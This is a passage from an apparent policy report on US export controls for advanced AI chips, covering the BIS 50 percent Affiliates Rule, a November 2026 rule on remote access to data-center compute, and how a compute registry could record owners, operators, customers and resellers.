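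A listed company can avoid the automatic restriction by cutting its stake from 50 percent to 49. But if the exporter knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer and can't find out how much, it still has to resolve the question, get a license or find an exception that applies. *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls with New “50 Percent Rule”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes BIS's warning that the rule creates an "affirmative duty" to determine other parties' ownership. Mondaq adds that minority stakes call for extra checks too.

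The part of the Affiliates Rule most worth copying is its treatment of missing information. If a buyer has a known listed shareholder but the size of the stake is unknown, the buyer may not get its chips, so it has a reason to show the exporter its shareholder list. A UK company that can't identify its owners, by contrast, can file a statement saying so and carry on trading. An AI compute registry could follow the Affiliates Rule by treating an unexplained gap in a filing as a reason to delay a delivery.

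The rule's history also shows why a registry should record ownership percentages rather than conclusions. A company half-owned by a listed company became restricted on 29 September 2025, stopped being restricted that November, and may become restricted again in January 2027, all with no change in its ownership. A registry that recorded only "restricted" or "not restricted" would have to change the company's entry each time, whereas an entry of "50 percent" would stay correct and let an official apply whichever rule was in force. The rule may also change, because BIS has yet to consider the public comments on it, of which Federal Register (2025) lists 29.

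### Renting chips under the November 2026 rule

A company can train a model in a data center without owning the chips or shares in the data center. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside export controls, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another Wiley alert. A Chinese company that couldn't import a particular chip could therefore rent one in another country.

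BIS narrowed that position with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a license if all of these are true:

1. It is supplying advanced AI chips, or certain products that contain them, for use in a data center.
2. It has "knowledge" that the data center will provide direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely.
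3. The access is for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The test applies to the customer and the customer's parent, regardless of where the data center is or who owns it. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Like the score in MIRI's draft treaty, TPP adjusts a chip's speed for the bit length of the numbers it processes, which avoids most of the confusion over number formats in BIS's 2024 proposal. The threshold is also far lower than that proposal's, since 758 H100s, or just over 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell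 chips, are enough to exceed it.

The duty to get a license can pass from the chip supplier to someone else. If a data center starts serving such a customer after the chips arrive, BIS requires a license from the data center's "owner, operator" or another party making the transfer. At a campus with Hyperion's structure, the venture and the tenant could each assume that the other would apply. Data centers that already served these customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license.

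The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It makes an exception for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as someone reports the transactions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the US-headquartered companies file these reports monthly. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must do the reporting, which would normally be the company's supplier. Its account is the safer guide because its lawyers advise the companies that would have to file.

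These two licensing requirements can lead to different results for the same building. Suppose a US fund owns 80 percent of a venture in Malaysia and a Chinese company owns 20 percent. The venture buys 10,000 H100s and rents them all to the Chinese company. The venture's ultimate parent is presumably the US fund, so the supplier could use the exception for US-headquartered companies. But the supplier would still need a license for remote access if it knew about the rental, because the customer is Chinese and is renting far more than 758 chips.

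Earlier US rules were based on other roles. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, had an exception for small exports of computing power. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), that exception treated the chips' owner as their final recipient. Under that definition, the final recipient would be the Malaysian venture, not the Chinese tenant.

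### Headquarters, parents and linked sites

BIS defines "significant" with a number, but its summary of the rule gives no percentage or other test for "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". News reports on Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, illustrate the difficulty. Stan calls it a Singapore company, while *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), published the same day, calls it Chinese.

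Two suppliers could reasonably choose different headquarters for a company that is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its top managers in Singapore and most of its engineers in Shanghai. The ultimate parent can be just as hard to identify. If a Chinese company and a Singaporean company each own half of a customer, neither counts as a parent under a test of "more than half", but both do under a test of "at least half". Whether a supplier needs a license to rent the customer 1,000 H100s may depend on which test the supplier uses.

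BIS partly covers such cases by requiring checks that go beyond the license test. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by persons in the countries concerned. A supplier would therefore have to investigate a Chinese shareholder's 10 percent stake in a customer, even though a stake of that size would rarely make the shareholder the customer's ultimate parent. After finding the stake, the supplier might still not know what to do about it.

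It is also unclear whose computing power to add together. BIS's introduction refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Suppose two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 400 H100s in the same data center. Each has about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 12.7 million. The first wording suggests testing each customer separately, and the second combining their totals.

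Capacity at "linked data centers" also counts together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unlike BIS's earlier definitions of a cluster, this description has no minimum network speed. An operator might rent 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites. Each site has 4.7 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million, which is above it. Many cloud companies copy data between sites as a backup, and it isn't clear how much copying makes two sites a unified whole.

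Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding sites together key issues, and suggests that companies consider commenting on them to BIS. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they provide to customers from the restricted countries separate. That could be sensible, since it makes the total easier to measure, but an operator could also use it to keep each of the three sites below the threshold.

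Other criticism concerns the choice of countries and the evidence for it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for giving no country-by-country account of the risk. Malaysia asked Washington for clarification and plans to notify 117 approved data center projects once it has the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Singapore's government was consulting companies about the effect on them and said it didn't condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce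 ministry threatened countermeasures.

BIS defends the rule as a logical extension of existing controls, because companies from these countries already needed a license to receive the chips themselves. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks renting should be exempt, but it doesn't help a supplier decide where a customer has its headquarters. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could clarify the terms after that. It may need to ask the Treasury and the National Security Council what they meant, since its press release (2026) states that they wrote the rule.

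### A separate record for each role

A registry could avoid choosing one owner by recording all seven roles. The building's operator would open the entry and name the other parties, and each of them would confirm its role. The entry for Hyperion would name the venture as owner of the land and buildings and Meta as operator and customer. It would also name the chips' owner and list the venture's shareholders with their percentage stakes.

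An official could then apply any of the tests to the same entry. They could identify Blue Owl's funds with a 25 percent test, find Meta by searching for operators, and apply the Affiliates Rule using only the percentages and the Entity List. If the law changed, nobody would have to file again. Each link should have a start and an end date, so that a reader could see whether a change in the entry came from a sale, a new tenant or a new lender.

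Separate roles also prevent double counting, provided that the chips appear only once in the registry. The chip owner would report the number of chips, and the other parties would only link to that figure. The confirmations would also catch some mistakes, such as an operator naming a chip owner that denies owning the chips.

BIS's January 2026 licensing rule for some advanced chip exports is a partial precedent for recording users. Applicants must list remote users who are located in China, Russia or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The requirement therefore applies to a Chinese company's office in London as well as a British company's office in Beijing. But the list is part of a license application, so it doesn't cover users of chips that need no license.

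The time needed to file an entry would depend mostly on how hard each role is to establish. BIS estimates that its general application form takes just under 30 minutes to submit, while a request to remove or change an entry on the Entity List takes 15 hours. Naming a landowner would probably take closer to 30 minutes, and tracing a parent company through several countries closer to 15 hours. If six roles took half an hour each and the ultimate parent took 15 hours, an entry would take 18 hours, and the first round of filings for 2,000 buildings would take 36,000 hours. These are rough guesses, and the total would be higher if the registrar wanted a parent for every role.

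A registry could limit the expense of recording customers by covering only the large ones. A cloud company may have thousands of customers, but only a few can be large. A site with 100,000 H100s has room for at most 131 customers who each rent 758 chips or more at the same time. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle. EU colocation operators have struggled to report on tenants whose contracts keep their data confidential, and a list of who rents which chips would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. The registrar would have to keep the customer records private, so outside researchers couldn't check them.

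The registry needs a narrower rule for lenders. Investors can trade bonds at any time, so a list of Hyperion's bondholders could soon be out of date. It would be more useful to record who acts for the bondholders, what property or shares they could take over, and which events would allow this.

Recording roles separately is better than using a single "owner" field, because officials could at least see which role a filer was claiming. But an entry could still name a nominee as the customer's parent, as the UK register did at Lemixton, and the registrar would still need to define "operator" for buildings where two firms share the work.

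### Rented and resold compute

The customer's role is the easiest to hide, because renting leaves no deed or share certificate. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each rental comes to about 11.1 million TPP, just below the threshold in the November rule, but the customer has 7,000 chips in total. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the chips could perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in a year, close to the 10^26 at which the 2023 executive order would have required a report on a model. Training one model across ten separate groups of chips would be slow and awkward, but the customer could train several smaller models instead.

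A registry could find this customer by requiring operators to report rentals well below the threshold, perhaps from 100 H100s upward, and adding up each customer's rentals across all operators. The records would have to use the ultimate parent's identifier, because otherwise the customer could rent through ten subsidiaries with different names.

Resale is harder to deal with. Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a second reseller in Dubai, which rents them to a company in Shanghai. BIS's phrase "indirect access" covers this chain, but the chip supplier needs a license only if it has the required knowledge. The operator sees only the reseller in Singapore and may honestly report it as the customer. To identify the later customers, the registry would need each reseller to report its own large customers, a duty that a government can't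 easily enforce against a company abroad. The government could require domestic operators to put this duty in their contracts and cut off resellers that refuse. That would work best on the first reseller, which the operator can see, and less well on each one after that.

A company can also buy results instead of renting chips, either by paying a developer in another country to train a model for it or by paying for answers from an existing model. In both cases, the registry would correctly name the developer as the user. BIS's wording covers computing power provided "to or for" a company, which may include training on its behalf, but buying answers looks more like an ordinary sale of software.

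The length of a rental also matters, because TPP measures how fast chips can work regardless of how long a customer uses them. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a whole year stays below the threshold. One that rents 7,000 for five weeks is far above it, even though it gets slightly less computing. To compare them, the registry would need operators to report each customer's total chip-hours as well as the largest number of chips it had at once.
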